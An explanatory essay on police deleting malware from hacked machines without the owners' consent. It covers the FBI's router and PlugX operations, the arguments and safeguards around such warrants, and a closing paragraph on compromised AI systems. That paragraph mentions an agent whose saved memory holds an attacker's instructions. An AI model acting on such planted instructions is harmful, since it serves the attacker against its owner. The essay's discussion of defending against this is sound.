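In December 2023, the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of American home and office routers that Chinese state hackers had hijacked, and blocked the routers' contact with the botnet. Restarting a router undid the block, so a power cut could remove the protection unless the owner had taken other steps. By January 2025, the FBI had also deleted the spying program PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. French investigators and the security company Sekoia had found a way to make PlugX delete itself.

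One argument for deleting malware without the machine owner's consent is that the harm can fall on other people. Ransomware attacks involving Gootloader cost at least 44 American victims about $28.8 million, or roughly $650,000 each, while the owner of a hacked website may have lost nothing. Waiting for that owner's consent leaves others exposed, and the owner may never answer. Criminals have also already changed the machine without permission, so deleting their program partly restores it.

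Critics object that police might damage computers when they remove malware remotely. A command that is harmless on a test machine could crash a hospital server with an unusual setup, and the hospital would not know why. Deleting malware can also destroy evidence of what the intruder took. An owner who never hears about the operation may leave the original weakness unfixed, so the machine can be infected again.

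One objection in principle is that a single warrant can let police enter thousands of computers whose owners are not suspected of anything, and that no owner can contest it beforehand. If courts become used to approving deletions, investigators may ask for broader powers, such as changing passwords or installing updates.

Since 2016, US federal court rules have let one judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant. In the router and PlugX operations, the FBI tested its commands beforehand and said the commands did not collect the contents of the machines. It notified owners through their internet providers when it had no other way to reach them. A US warrant gives no authority over machines abroad, so other countries have to run their own operations.

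These safeguards make a strong case for deleting a known program with a tested command, but they work less well for many compromised AI systems. A robot might be moving when the command arrives, and interrupting a large computing cluster could destroy days of work. If an agent has saved an attacker's instructions, police would have to edit a file that also contains the owner's notes and preferences. A hijacked model server may have no malware to delete, in which case police could only close its port or add a password, and either might lock out people the owner meant to let in. In these cases, it is safer for the host or internet provider to warn the owner, set a deadline and disconnect the machine if nothing changes.
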